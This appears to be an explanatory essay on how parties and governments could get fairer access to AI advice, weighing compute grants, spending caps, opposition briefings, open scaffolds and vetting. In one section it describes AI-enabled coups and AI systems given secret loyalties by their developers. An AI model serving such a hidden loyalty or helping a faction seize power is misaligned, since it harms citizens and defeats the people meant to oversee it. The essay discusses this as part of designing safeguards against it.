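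A party would have to trust such an office with its plans, and a hostile majority could close it. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise both parties, and a new majority cut off its funding in 1995. Sharp and colleagues add that redistributing compute could take it from large projects that benefit society. They also warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. Vouchers that parties could spend with any provider would avoid that problem, but each party would have to find its own engineers.

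Someone also has to decide who qualifies. Germany's parliament funded other parties' political foundations but not the one close to the far-right AfD, without a law that set out the criteria. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled that this violated the AfD's rights. Parliament then passed a law that excludes foundations that don't support the constitutional order.

Sharp and colleagues discuss a broader entitlement called universal basic agency, under which every citizen is owed access to AI agents because agents are useful for almost any goal. The agents would have to be good enough to make a real difference, even if other people had better ones or more of them. This would help a citizen appeal against a tax bill, but it would help less in an election, where a party with one decent agent can still lose to a party with a thousand.

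### Limits on spending

Another way to make access more equal is to cap spending. Britain limits what parties can spend on campaigns, and it counts free or heavily discounted services at their market value, so a donor couldn't get round the limit by giving a party tokens. But the national limit covers only the year before a general election, so a party could run its simulations before then and keep the results.

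The government could also easily get around a cap by having its ministries run the same simulations as official business. A party with its own server could run an open-weight model without leaving a bill to audit. Both problems already exist in campaign finance, but advice is easier to hide than a television advertisement.

In some countries a cap would be illegal. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on candidates' spending as a restriction on free speech but allowed limits on contributions. Sharp and colleagues also worry that limits on the power of agents could hold back innovation.

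Caps might even protect incumbents. The political scientist Gary Jacobson found in 1978 that challengers' spending affected American congressional elections much more than incumbents' spending did, probably because voters already knew the incumbents. If AI advice works the same way, a cap low enough to matter would hurt the opposition more than the government. This is a good reason to prefer grants if a country has to choose between grants and caps.

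### Briefings for opposition leaders

Some governments share a small amount of secret information with their political opponents. American presidential candidates have received intelligence briefings since 1952, when President Truman offered them to both parties' nominees.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that shows why this could help. Treasure is in one of two places, and two players each choose one place to search. If only one player chooses correctly, that player gets all the treasure. Otherwise they split it equally. When neither player knows where the treasure is, each can expect half. If only one knows, that player can expect three-quarters, and if both know, each gets half again. The paper uses the game to show that public advice may fail to help the side it is meant for, but when both parties are legitimate,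 the purpose of a briefing is to make them equal in this way.

A second example from the same paper shows how a government could still cheat without telling a lie. There are four equally likely situations. If both sides know the situation, the government is sure to win in two of them and the opposition in the other two. If the briefing always reveals the situation, each side wins half the time. If it reveals only the two that favour the government, the government always wins in those two and wins half the time in the others, which is three-quarters of the time overall. An independent official should therefore decide what goes into the briefing.

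The opposition may not want secret briefings anyway. In 2024 Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, refused the security clearance needed to read secret material on foreign interference, saying it would restrict what an opposition leader could say in public. Also, a leader who isn't allowed to repeat a secret to colleagues probably isn't allowed to type it into a commercial AI model either, so the briefing would have to come with a secure system.

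### Open scaffolds and training

Sharing scaffolds is cheaper than sharing compute. A parliament could maintain a shared scaffold with current procedure, voting records and budget tables built in. Every party would then start from the same tools, but each would know how its rivals' adviser worked and could write documents designed to mislead it, so parties would need to be able to change their own copies. Parties would still have to pay to run open software. Ord expects open weights to matter somewhat less, for both good and ill, as performance depends more on inference.

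Training may be the most neglected remedy. In the Kenyan trial, access to advice left the weaker businesses worse off on average, so a better model could conceivably leave an inexperienced party worse off too. By practicing on past decisions with known results, aides would at least learn how often the model is wrong and when they are right to overrule it. It is unclear whether such training would narrow the gap between two parties, since the better-staffed party might learn more from the same course.

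### Sharing power to prevent its seizure

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few officials or company executives could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman ability in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and use it to gain enough power for a coup. AI systems could also be loyal to one leader, either openly or through a secret loyalty built in by their developers.

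One proposal is for AI developers to share their most advanced systems with several independent groups, so that no group has such abilities alone. Under this proposal, developers would also enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and governments would buy AI for critical purposes from more than one provider. A legislature could then use a system comparable to the executive's to examine what the executive was planning.

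Their aim is to stop a takeover, which requires less than a fair election does. A court with a tenth of the government's compute might still notice that an emergency decree was illegal, whereas a party with a tenth of its rival's compute might lose. But the proposal also covers the case where the strongest systems never go on sale, which grants to parties would not address. In that case, two parties with identical subscriptions can still face a government that has a much better system.

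### Arming dangerous actors

The most serious objection to equal access is that some of the people it helps will be dangerous. Mattsson and colleagues prove a version of this for an AI that advises an attacker and a defender without knowing which is which. Finding the best strategy in a complicated contest may be too hard for either side alone, but an attacker who has seen the defender's best strategy can calculate its own much more easily. So an adviser that always publicly gives the defender enough information to play perfectly also enables the attacker to do the same.

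The proof covers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it assumes advice good enough for perfect play. Less complete advice might still help the defender more. But political questions often have the same difficulty. An opposition party might ask how a government could discourage the party's supporters from voting, so that it can watch for the signs, and a government that wanted to discourage them could ask the same question.

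Even an adviser wholly on the defender's side can leave the defender worse off. In another of the paper's games, an attacker doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak and settles for a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. If an AI can publicly prove that a strong defender is strong, the attacker concludes from its silence that the defender is weak and attacks in force. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

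Larger budgets may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on hacking challenges and on investigating attacks. Success at hacking rose with spending, and one cheap model was still solving new challenges after 800 steps. In the investigations, runs that cost more weren't reliably better. These results come from only one benchmark of each kind, but they suggest that giving everyone public compute would favor attackers. *The Inference Gap* adds that safety tests at a fixed budget miss what the same model can do when it reasons for longer, so a compute grant could give users abilities nobody had tested.

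One compromise is to share strategic advice widely but withhold particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests. This would deal with the worst technical risks without disadvantaging ordinary parties, but it wouldn't stop a violent movement from getting excellent advice on recruitment.

The other compromise is to vet users, as AI companies already do when they give approved organisations early access to a new model. In politics, a government that controlled the vetting would have a strong incentive to judge its opponents dangerous. An electoral commission or a court would be a better judge, but as Mattsson and colleagues point out, an attacker can behave well until it gets the advice.
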